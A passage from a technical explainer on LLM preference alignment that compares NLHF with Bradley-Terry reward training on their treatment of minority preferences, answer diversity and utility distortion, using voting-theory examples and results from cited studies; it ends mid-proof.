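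In another population, 60% ranked blue first and 40% ranked red first. The self-play copy answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option, so the 40% almost never got their favourite. The reward-trained copy also answered blue when choosing between red and blue, but switched to red when the researchers added green, which nobody ranked first.

### Could a different payoff match people's preferences?

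If using win rates as payoffs leads to the wrong proportions, different payoffs might lead to the right ones. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study games in which the payoff for answering y against a rival's z is Ψ(P(y over z)), for some function Ψ, instead of the win rate P(y over z). They first ask which functions preserve NLHF's *Condorcet consistency* (the policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one) and *Smith consistency* (it never gives a response outside the Smith set).

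A game is Condorcet consistent if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half, and smaller than Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. The function doesn't even have to be increasing. For functions that are continuous at one half, Smith consistency also requires

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2),

so that one side's gain from a lopsided vote equals the other side's loss. Shi and colleagues warn that some preference models in use may break this rule, because their estimates of P(y over z) and P(z over y) don't always add up to 1.

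Many payoffs meet both conditions, and they can give very different results for the same group. In the three-group example, using the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) gives A, B and C probabilities of about 63%, 9% and 28%, close to the NLHF result. A payoff that depends only on which side has the majority also meets both conditions, although it isn't continuous, and it gives each response a probability of one third. Group b's favourite gets 9% or 33% depending on which payoff is used, and the two conditions don't determine that choice. In a 60/40 split between two responses, all these payoffs give the minority's favourite zero probability, since the other response is a Condorcet winner.

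Shi and colleagues consider a stricter standard, *preference matching*. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the target probability of each response is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. If users prefer one of two responses 60/40, the target is to give that response 60% of the time and the other 40%. They prove that no smooth Ψ makes this target the unique equilibrium in every case, even if Condorcet consistency is not required.

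The theorem requires that when the two players give different responses, the payoff depend only on the ratio of those responses' target probabilities, which is what pairwise comparisons reveal. When they give the same response, the payoff must be a constant. Neither rule may change with n, the number of possible responses. A payoff that does depend on n shows why this last condition matters. Let q(y) be the target probability of response y. When the policy gives y and its rival gives a different response z, the policy receives −q(z)/q(y). When both give the same response, the policy receives n − 1.

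Against a rival that always answers z, the target policy gives each other response y with probability q(y) and loses q(z)/q(y) when it does, an expected loss of q(y) · q(z)/q(y) = q(z). The n − 1 other responses together add up to an expected loss of (n − 1) · q(z), and the expected gain from matching the rival's answer is exactly the same amount. The total is zero for every z, so no rival can exploit the target policy. But the reward for matching has to grow with n, the number of possible responses, which is enormous and unknown for a language model. The game is also no longer a contest for votes, since the policy gains only when it gives the same answer as its rival.

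The theorem covers only games of this kind. Shi and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues achieved preference matching in reward-based training by slightly changing the training objective. Kim and colleagues propose a separate rule meant to produce shares proportional to group size.

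## Does Bradley-Terry training treat minorities better or worse?

Bradley-Terry reward learning, the standard method, treats some minorities better than NLHF does and others worse. NLHF's unbeaten policy can ignore an outvoted group, and when it mixes responses, the proportions don't follow group sizes. This counts against NLHF only if Bradley-Terry does better. Bradley-Terry starts from the same comparisons but picks the response with the best average record against the alternatives, even if one of them beats it head to head.

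### Why the scores follow average win rates

Halpern and colleagues prove the link to Borda scores in an idealised setting. The developer knows P(y over z) exactly for every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response can have any score, whatever the others have. Let D(y) be the probability that the developer's sampling produces y. Bradley-Terry training looks for the scores r that minimise the loss

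L(r) = −E[P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where E is the average over independent draws of y and z from D. The loss is large when the scores give a low probability to a choice that people often make.

If the score of one response y rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate

D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

where E_z is the average over z alone. The first term in the brackets is the win rate that the scores predict for y against z, and the second is the true win rate. At the minimum this rate must be zero for every response, since otherwise a small change to one score would lower the loss. So

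E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y over z)].

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises with r(y) because σ is increasing. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score, so the two rankings are identical.

The proof requires the best-fitting scores to be finite. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, the fit keeps improving as that response's score rises, so no finite score is best.

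Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Both papers assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, an assumption the proof above doesn't need. In 2024, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for training on human feedback.

In the three-group example, the Borda scores and the fitted scores are:

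| Response | Win rates against the other two | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 against B, 0.45 against C | 0.55 | 0.477 |
| B | 0.35 against A, 0.80 against C | 0.575 | 0.545 |
| C | 0.55 against A, 0.20 against B | 0.375 | 0 |

The fitted scores imply that 48% of people prefer A to B, 63% prefer B to C and 38% prefer C to A. The true figures are 65%, 80% and 55%. The fit removes the cycle by understating each preference by about 17 percentage points.

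B gets the highest Bradley-Terry reward, although nearly two thirds of people prefer A to B. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy always answers B. Group b, with 35% of the people, always gets its favourite, which the unbeaten policy gives only 10% of the time. Group c, with 20%, always gets its last choice.

With a KL penalty of strength τ, the probability of each response is proportional to μ(y) · e^(r(y)/τ), where μ(y) is its probability under the reference model and r(y) is its score. Suppose the reference model gives all three responses equally often and τ is 0.1. Because A and B have similar scores, the policy then answers B about two thirds of the time and A about one third. It answers C less than 1% of the time, so the penalty mostly helps group c by giving it its second choice.

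### When the majority can live with the minority's favourite

With a different pattern of disagreement, Bradley-Terry training gives a minority its favourite. Suppose 55% of people rank the responses A, C, B and the other 45% rank them C, B, A. A beats each of the others with 55% of the vote, so it is the Condorcet winner and the unbeaten policy always gives it, even though 45% of people rank it last.

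A's Borda score is 0.55. C wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B, so its Borda score is 0.725. Bradley-Terry training therefore picks C, the favourite of the 45% minority and the second choice of everyone else. The minority benefits because the fitted scores wrongly imply that 63% of people prefer C to A, when only 45% do.

If more than half of all people share a favourite response, A, the unbeaten policy always answers A. When Bradley-Terry training picks a different response, X, people outside the majority do better on average, at least as measured by Borda score. This is because X must have a higher Borda score than A overall, and a response's overall score is a weighted average of its score within the majority and its score among everyone else. Nothing scores higher than A within the majority, so X must score higher than A among everyone else.

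But Bradley-Terry training can leave a small group worse off. Suppose 51% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 4% rank them C, A, B. The unbeaten policy answers A. Bradley-Terry training produces a policy that answers B, whose Borda score is 0.705 against 0.53 for A. The change from A to B gives the 45% their first choice instead of their last, but it gives the 4% their last choice instead of their second.

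The table compares the three examples without a KL penalty, again with a utility of 1 for a first choice, 0.5 for a second and 0 for a last.

| Example | Group | Utility under the unbeaten policy | Utility under Bradley-Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-group cycle | a, 45% | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| | b, 35% | 0.25 | 1 |
| | c, 20% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Shared second choice | 55% | 1 | 0.5 |
| | 45% | 0 | 1 |
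| Small third group | 51% | 1 | 0.5 |
| | 45% | 0 | 1 |
| | 4% | 0.5 | 0 |

These utilities are equally spaced, which favors Bradley-Terry training because a response's average utility then equals its Borda score. With other utilities, the worst-case loss of average utility under Bradley-Terry training can be larger than under NLHF.

Neither method is better for minorities in general. Bradley-Terry training favours a minority whose favourite response is widely acceptable, because each person who ranks a response above another raises its score. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding breadth of acceptability, a trait that critics of Borda's rule associate with blandness. NLHF is better for a small group when others find the group's least favourite response broadly acceptable, but a majority prefers something else to it.

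Neither Bradley-Terry training nor the unbeaten policy helps a minority whose favourite response most people rank last. That response loses every head-to-head vote, so the unbeaten policy never gives it. Its Borda score is also below one half, and since Borda scores average one half, some other response must score higher.

With only two responses, the methods always agree, because the Borda ranking is then the majority vote. Kim and colleagues prove that neither method guarantees a group's favourite even a small fixed fraction of the group's population share.

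The KL penalty affects the two methods differently, however. In the earlier 60/40 split with an even-handed reference model, the minority's response keeps 1.7% of the probability under Bradley-Terry training at τ = 0.1, compared with 27% under NLHF. At τ = 1, Bradley-Terry training gives exactly 60/40, while NLHF gives about 52/48. Reward scores are log-odds and NLHF's payoffs are win rates, so the same τ doesn't set an equally strong penalty in both methods, and these figures don't show that either one treats minorities better.

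The minority's gain in the 55/45 example also depends on the majority ranking its lower choices honestly. If the whole majority claimed to rank C last, C's Borda score would fall to 0.45 and A would win. A would also win if only part of the majority did this, as long as that part made up just over 35% of all users. Under NLHF the majority has no reason to lie, since it already gets A.

### Dependence on the sampled alternatives

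In the 55/45 example, C wins because the developer also sampled B, which is nobody's favourite. If only A and C were available, A would win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw the same reversal when they added green to their colour test.

How often B appears matters as well. Suppose the sampling produces A and C equally often, and B makes up a share b of all samples. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, C's Borda score minus A's is

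0.5b − 0.05.

C wins if B makes up more than a tenth of the samples, and A wins if B makes up less. A developer who samples from a weak model that often produces B will train a policy that gives the minority its favourite, C. If the developer instead samples from a better model that rarely produces B, the trained policy will give everyone A, even though their opinions are the same. The unbeaten policy is A in both cases, provided the preference model is accurate for every pair.

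In the three-group cycle, changing only how often each response is sampled as an alternative can make any of the three win. If the sampled alternatives are 60% A, 10% B and 30% C, the proportions of the unbeaten mixture, all three Borda scores are one half. With equal proportions, B wins. With 70% A, 5% B and 25% C, the smallest group's favourite, C, wins with a score of 0.52, against 0.495 for A and 0.47 for B. C wins because most of its opponents are A, which it narrowly beats.

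Near-duplicates have the same effect. With one copy each of A, B and C, B wins. Suppose the developer also samples a second wording of B that everyone finds equally good. The two wordings of B now make up half of the alternatives, which helps A, because 65% of people prefer A to B. A's Borda score becomes 0.5625 and B's 0.5375, so A wins and group b gets its last choice instead of its first.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a fix, which Halpern and colleagues describe. They place the responses in a space where distance measures difference, and weight each sampled response by how much of the space lies closer to it than to any other. Two wordings of B would then split B's weight, and if A, B and C fill equal regions, B would win again. They prove that with these weights and a small penalty on large scores, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the other responses' scores.

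The repair depends on how the developer chooses to measure distance between responses. The theorem assumes that people's preferences change only gradually between nearby responses. That assumption may fail when two wordings look almost identical to most people but one of them insults a minority. The weighting would then count the two as repeats, even though the difference matters to the minority.

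### Majority-vote labels

Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. For each pair, the share of people who prefer one response to the other is rounded to 0 or 1 before the fit, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of its head-to-head majority votes that it wins. Ranking responses by this share is the *Copeland rule*, which always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

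In the 55/45 example, A wins both of its votes, so the minority gets its last choice, as it does under NLHF. In the three-group cycle, each response wins one vote and loses one, so all three scores are equal and training with a KL penalty leaves the reference policy unchanged.

But this assumes that the label reflects the majority of the whole population, and a handful of annotators often gets a close vote wrong. With three annotators per pair, a 55% majority wins the vote only about 57% of the time, and C would still come out ahead of A. A overtakes C only with at least 19 annotators per pair. So with typical labelling budgets, majority labels help the majority's favourite but don't always make it win.

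### A lower bound on what a distinctive group loses

The examples so far give each response its own score. A real reward model calculates scores from shared parameters. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) study how much reward a group loses from this sharing when its preferences differ from everyone else's. They define the group's *alignment gap* as the reward it would get from a policy trained only for it, minus the reward it gets from the policy trained on pooled comparisons. Both rewards include the KL penalty. They assume the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response.

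Their theorem says that for a group with population share w,

gap ≥ K · ε · (1 − w) / τ².

K combines constants that describe the features and the policy. ε measures how distinctive the group is. It equals the distance between the group's preferences and those of a chosen comparison group, minus the largest distance between the comparison group and any of the remaining groups. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences.

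The proof has four steps:

1. Pooled training fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size.
2. That average must differ from the distinctive group's own preferences by at least ε · (1 − w).
3. A small change in the reward parameters can shift the predicted preferences only slightly, so the pooled parameters must also be some distance from the group's own.
4. Different rewards lead to different policies, and the group's loss grows with the square of the distance between the parameters.

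The last step should therefore also square ε · (1 − w), but the published formula does not. The argument supports at most the smaller bound with ε² · (1 − w)². The gap still grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. If one group is ten times the size of the other, the corrected bound is a hundred times larger for the minority than for the majority.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward, but it does not show that NLHF would do better. If two groups would be best served by different policies, no single policy can be best for both, however the developer trains it.

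### Single-reward experiments with simulated groups

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect in 2024, in a small test with GPT-2 and simulated annotators. A sentiment classifier and a length count determined the preferences, with 80% of the comparisons favouring positive film reviews and 20% favouring short ones. The policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

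In a larger test, GPT-4 played the annotators. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model at each of four group ratios and checked how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
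|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

Most of the minority's loss has occurred by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. From that point on, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. A policy trained on this model would often move away from what the minority wants.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that total accuracy falls from 0.686 to 0.568 as the ratio of majority to minority goes from 1:1 to 10:1, but that total weights both groups equally. Weighted by group size, accuracy at 10:1 is 0.689, about the same as at 1:1, so a developer who checks only the size-weighted figure could easily miss the drop.

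The trained policies show a similar pattern. GPT-4 compared their answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model, Tulu 2 7B. In one pair of groups, one group preferred friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones. Raising the ratio of majority to minority from 1:1 to 10:1 left the majority's win rate at about 56% but cut the minority's from 52.6% to 45%, so the minority would have been better off with the original model. Each figure is imprecise because there were only 50 prompts, but the minority's win rate also fell below 50% for the two other pairs of groups.

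These experiments support the claim that pooled reward learning follows the larger group's preferences. They don't compare reward learning with NLHF, which would use the same pooled preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues propose training for the worst-off group instead.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) report similar gaps on two benchmarks that separate common preferences from rare ones. A standard Bradley-Terry model predicted 79% of majority choices and 31% of minority choices on the first benchmark, and 88% and 57% on the second. Giving the reward model information about the individual user did not reliably help. On the first benchmark, two of the three personalised methods they tested predicted only 31% and 34% of minority choices.

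### Evidence from human annotators

Studies with human annotators give less direct evidence, because the three below do not vary the ratio between groups as Chakraborty and colleagues did.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used comparisons from people in seven countries. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they regarded those as representing majority opinion. A general-purpose reward model predicted 58.6% of these people's choices on average, and further training on comparisons from each person's own country raised this to 62.1%. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.9% for Mexico but fell from 64.1% to 61.8% for South Africa. This suggests that a general model misses some national differences, but it doesn't show that the model serves majorities better, since the study gives no comparable figure for majorities.

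In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same Bradley-Terry model on 25 overlapping subsets of users and compared its predictions for people inside and outside the training data. In one of their two datasets, the model did markedly worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Differences in English proficiency or choice of topic did not explain the gap. But nearly all of these people came from a second wave of recruitment, so the gap may be due to some feature of that wave rather than to education.

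A third study looks at disagreement among individual annotators rather than between groups. In theory, when a Bradley-Terry model compares only two responses, each with its own free score, it should score them nearly equally if annotators are evenly split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that trained models don't behave this way. They used two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair, and trained some models on the majority's label and others on every annotator's label. Both kinds of model predicted about as strong a preference when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, so keeping the dissenting labels in the training data was not enough to make the scores reflect the disagreement.

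## Does preference training drift toward bland answers?

People who call a model's answers bland may mean that it gives everyone the same answer, or that its answer is a compromise few people would choose first. Either can be true without the other. In the 60/40 split between two responses, the unbeaten policy gives everyone the same answer, but most people like that answer best. A model could also change its wording every time and still always give a cautious compromise.

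### When the middle answer wins

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, L, M and R, and M lies between the other two.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | L | M | R |
| 45% | R | M | L |
| 5% | M | L | R |
| 5% | M | R | L |

M beats L by 55% to 45%, because everyone who favours R or M prefers M to L. M beats R by the same margin, and L and R tie. M is therefore the Condorcet winner, and NLHF always gives it. Bradley-Terry training also picks M, whose Borda score is 0.55, against 0.475 for both L and R. Fitted scores of about 0.2 for M and 0 for L and R match all three comparisons, so they don't distort anyone's preferences here.

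Only 10% of people would have chosen M. Whether the other 90% should mind depends on how much they like M, their second choice. Suppose people in the two wings get a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from their last choice. The table shows their expected utility if M is worth 0.9 to them and if it is worth 0.1.

| Policy | M is worth 0.9 | M is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always M | 0.9 | 0.1 |
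| L or R on a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The favourite of a randomly drawn person | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The wings do better with M than with either lottery if M is worth more than 0.5 to them, and worse if it is worth less. Comparisons between two responses can't distinguish these cases, because people rank the responses in the same order in both. A developer could distinguish them by asking annotators whether they would rather have M or a coin toss between L and R. Someone who maximises expected utility will take M exactly when it is worth more than 0.5. Ordinary preference data doesn't include such questions.

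The case for compromise is strong if M is worth 0.9, because nobody gets their last choice and the wings lose little compared with getting their favourite. A cautious person might accept M even if it were worth slightly less than 0.5, to avoid a 50% chance of the worst outcome. Some answers, such as a summary that both sides of a dispute will read, also have to work for people who disagree.

The case against starts with the fact that voters have to compromise because they will all live under the same government, but two users who ask a chatbot the same question don't need the same answer. If the model could give L to one wing and R to the other, M would be the right answer for only a tenth of people. To do this, the model would have to know who is asking or present both options in one answer. If it can do neither, it still has to choose, and M may be a poor choice, as when everyone ranks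 a joke second but nobody finds it funny.

### Why Borda scoring keeps the compromise longer

Bradley-Terry training and NLHF both favor M only because the wings are equal. Suppose 6% of the population moves from the right wing to the left, so that 51% rank the responses L, M, R and 39% rank them R, M, L. L now beats M by 51% to 49% and R by 56% to 44%. NLHF then always outputs L, the right wing's last choice.

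Bradley-Terry training still picks M, which has a Borda score of 0.55 against 0.535 for L. M loses narrowly to L, but it beats R with 61% of the vote, while L beats R with only 56%. Majority rule would pick L because it wins both of its contests, but Borda scoring also counts the margins.

If the left wing keeps growing and the right wing shrinks by the same amount, M's Borda score stays at 0.55, because its gains against R exactly offset its losses against L. L overtakes M when the left wing passes 52.5%, or 55% if R makes up half of the sampled alternatives instead of a third.

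Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a consensus response to which no subgroup strongly objects. That description is too generous if nine tenths of the people value M at 0.1. Borda has a reputation for blandness, but when the left wing has 51%, it is also the method that keeps the outvoted wing from getting its last choice.

### How many answers do people accept?

Asking people which answers they would accept recovers some of the information that comparisons leave out. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each prompt, and each could accept any number of the three responses they saw.

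In 70% of these judgments, the participant accepted more than one response. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the other accepted ones.

Chance alone would produce a figure close to the 79%, so it doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each acceptance were an independent draw at that rate, about 72% of responses would be accepted by at least two of three people, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. Chua and colleagues also say that the three language models that wrote the responses sometimes converged on safe or hedged positions, which probably made it easier for people to accept several of them.

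The study is still mild evidence that people often get some value from a second choice, although in 28% of the judgments the participant accepted only one response. It doesn't settle whether M is worth 0.6 or 0.9, since people might call it acceptable in both cases. It also suggests that a model could often vary its answers without making them much worse for users, whereas preference training tends to make answers less varied.

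### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. Whether this happens when preferences split 60/40 depends mainly on the KL penalty.

Bradley-Terry training gives the two responses scores that differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the reference model gives both responses equally often and the penalty has strength τ, the trained policy's odds of y against z are e^(0.405/τ), or 1.5^(1/τ). At τ = 1, the policy reproduces the 60/40 split. At τ = 0.1, its odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1.

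Under NLHF the odds of y over z are e^(0.1/τ), where 0.1 is the gap between the two responses' win rates. If the opponent answers y with probability p and z otherwise, y wins 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p) of comparisons and z wins 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p), so the gap is 0.1 for any p.

| Penalty strength τ | Bradley-Terry, y/z | NLHF, y/z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 52/48 |
| 0.25 | 84/16 | 60/40 |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | 73/27 |
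| 0.01 | over 99.99% y | over 99.99% y |

The two scales aren't comparable. In this split, NLHF at a given τ matches Bradley-Terry training at about four times that τ, but the factor rises to about 5.5 for a 90/10 split, so no single conversion works for every prompt. Scores can grow without limit while win rates can't exceed 1, so lopsided opinions affect a reward-trained policy more strongly. With either method, if the penalty is weak enough, the policy gives the leading answer almost every time, however small its lead.

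The match at τ = 1 also requires a reference model that gives both responses equal probability. If the reference gives y 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry training produces 86/14 instead of 60/40. In practice, the reference is often far from even. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that one response often had nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect length is part of the reason, since a response's probability shrinks with every added word.

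Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy reproduces the preferences implied by the reward scores. When the term was applied to all possible text, OPT-1.3B wrote gibberish, because almost all strings of words are meaningless and the term rewards spreading probability over them. Limiting it to responses that are plausible under the reference model avoided this. On Llama-2-7B, the limited version reduced the measured distance between the policy and the preferences implied by the reward scores from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from an exact match.

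GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that if two responses have equal rewards, training keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, however strong the KL penalty is, so an equally good but unusual answer stays unusual. They propose raising the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives.

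The same exponential effect magnifies the reward model's errors. If two responses are equally popular but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.2 higher, a policy with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that favors neither will give that one 88% of the time. Such mistakes are plausible, since *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed less well with people's ratings when people considered the responses similarly good. A model can therefore strongly favor one answer even when no majority prefers it.

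### Asking for several answers

Collapse also takes away the benefit of asking again. Cai and Zheng prove that the best of k responses can achieve a win rate of k/(k + 1), which shows how large that benefit can be.

The proof starts with k + 1 independent draws from the same policy and treats one as the rival. Each draw is equally likely to be the rival, so a user strictly prefers the rival to all the others at most one time in k + 1. At least one of the other k draws therefore matches or beats it at least k/(k + 1) of the time. To extend this result to rivals that don't copy the policy, Cai and Zheng define a game in which each of k + 1 players tries to produce a response that a user prefers to everyone else's. In a symmetric equilibrium, no rival does better against k copies of the policy than another copy would, so the guarantee holds against every rival. No higher guarantee is possible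 in general, because if users choose at random among k + 1 equally good responses, k of them will win only k/(k + 1) of the time.

NLHF can fall far short of this. Its policy may repeat the majority's answer every time, so its guarantee can stay near one half no matter how many answers the user draws.

The table compares the unbeaten policy with one that answers y 60% of the time and z 40% of the time, to show the value of varying the answers.

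| Number of draws | People who see their favourite, unbeaten policy | People who see their favourite, 60/40 policy | Minority members who see z, 60/40 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 64% |
| 3 | 60% | 88% | 78% |

The varied policy serves fewer people with a single draw but many more with two. The NLHF objective scores only single draws, so it never rewards a policy for the gain from a second draw. A KL penalty can preserve some of that gain by accident. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference, 47% of the minority would see z within two draws.

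### How alike are current models' answers?

Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They drew 50 responses to each request from each model and calculated how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request that they report in detail, the average similarity was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

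Unrelated responses have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of all same-request pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, but that does not explain all of it.

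Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the responses compared it to a river. The figure for the older models was 90%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people make that comparison when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

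Asking for originality reduces the sameness somewhat. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Where the sameness comes from

Comparing a model with its own earlier versions avoids the need for a human baseline. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) does this with Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They followed two versions, one that reasons at length before answering (Think) and one that answers directly (Instruct). The table shows the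 changes as percentages of the original model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from comparisons | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

In both versions, most of the loss of variety came before training on comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger drop in Think to its example answers, which came from only two other models. Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model and regained some variety from broader examples. It then lost a further 23 points when trained on comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model. But a GPT model judged some of those comparisons, so we can't infer from this loss how training handles disagreement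 between people.

Other evidence points more to comparisons as the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test got answers that all had the same meaning. These findings can be reconciled if, as the Olmo results suggest, the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data as well as the method.

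Less varied answers aren't always worse for users, because some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. In creative writing, a language model judge preferred the trained Olmo models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had become 63% less varied. A reader therefore gets a better story, but may notice after reading twenty that they are alike.

Preference training may drift toward bland answers partly because annotators see only a few answers at a time. An annotator who likes a familiar metaphor once doesn't have to read it every day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a *typicality bias*, a tendency of annotators to prefer familiar text to novel text. If most annotators share this bias, NLHF and Bradley-Terry training will both reproduce it, even without a minority to outvote.

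Training can also damage the ability to vary answers on purpose. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models trained to follow instructions can state the right probabilities for a set of answers but fail to produce the answers at those rates. This matters for NLHF whenever the unbeaten policy has to mix its answers. Self-play training taught a small model to do this in the colour experiment, but only with single words, and whether it would work for longer answers is an open question.

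A uniform default would matter less if people who want a different answer could ask for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training models toward one side of each of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon favoured that side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they became worse at answering from the opposing side when explicitly told to. In reward training and DPO, a weaker KL penalty increased this decline.

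The effect is probably smaller in released models, because these experiments were deliberately one-sided and ordinary training mixes many aims. The experiments also didn't include NLHF. But they weaken the defence that an outvoted user can always ask for something else. Such requests failed mainly because the models could no longer tell which of two answers matched the opposing view; the models seldom refused. Training them only to recognise which view an answer expressed restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

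## What welfare does the guarantee secure, overall and for each group?

Win rates don show how much users gain from an unbeaten policy, because a compromise that most people rank second could be worth nearly as much to them as their favourite, or almost nothing, without changing the comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a concept from voting theory. A policy's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility this policy achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 is ideal, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility is half of what it could have been.

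In the earlier 60/40 split, where the majority barely prefers y and the minority strongly prefers z, average utility is 0.33 for y and 0.67 for z, so a policy that always answers y has a distortion of about 2. If people always pick the response they like better, distortion has no upper limit. Suppose each member of the majority gets 0.01 from y and nothing from z, while each minority member gets 1 from z and nothing from y. Average utility is then 0.006 for y and 0.4 for z, and the unbeaten policy, which still answers y, has a distortion of 67.

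### What inconsistent answers reveal

Gölz and colleagues obtain a limit by assuming that people are somewhat inconsistent. A person whose utilities for responses y and z are u(y) and u(z) picks y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β is the same for everyone. This applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each person separately. The larger β is, the more reliably people pick the response they prefer. At β = 4, a person picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 98% of the time, but picks the better response 60% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1.

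How often people contradict themselves is now evidence of how much they care. In the first split above, the majority prefers y so weakly that z wins the pooled comparison unless β is above about 16.

The assumption differs from that of Bradley-Terry reward learning, which fits one set of scores to the whole population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single set of scores can't represent a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry formula but have different utilities.

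A shared β is a strong assumption, because it leaves weak preference as the only cause of inconsistency. Real annotators may be inconsistent because they are tired or reading in a second language, and their votes would then count for less, as if they cared less. The distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero utility is set. Adding the same positive amount to every utility would leave all the comparisons unchanged but move the distortion closer to 1.

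### From win rates to average utility

The proof of NLHF's bound turns a statement about win rates into one about average utility. Win probabilities depend on utilities through the curve σ, so Gölz and colleagues bound the curve with straight lines. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. If a person gets utility u from the policy's response and v from a rival's, then

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv).

There are two cases to check:

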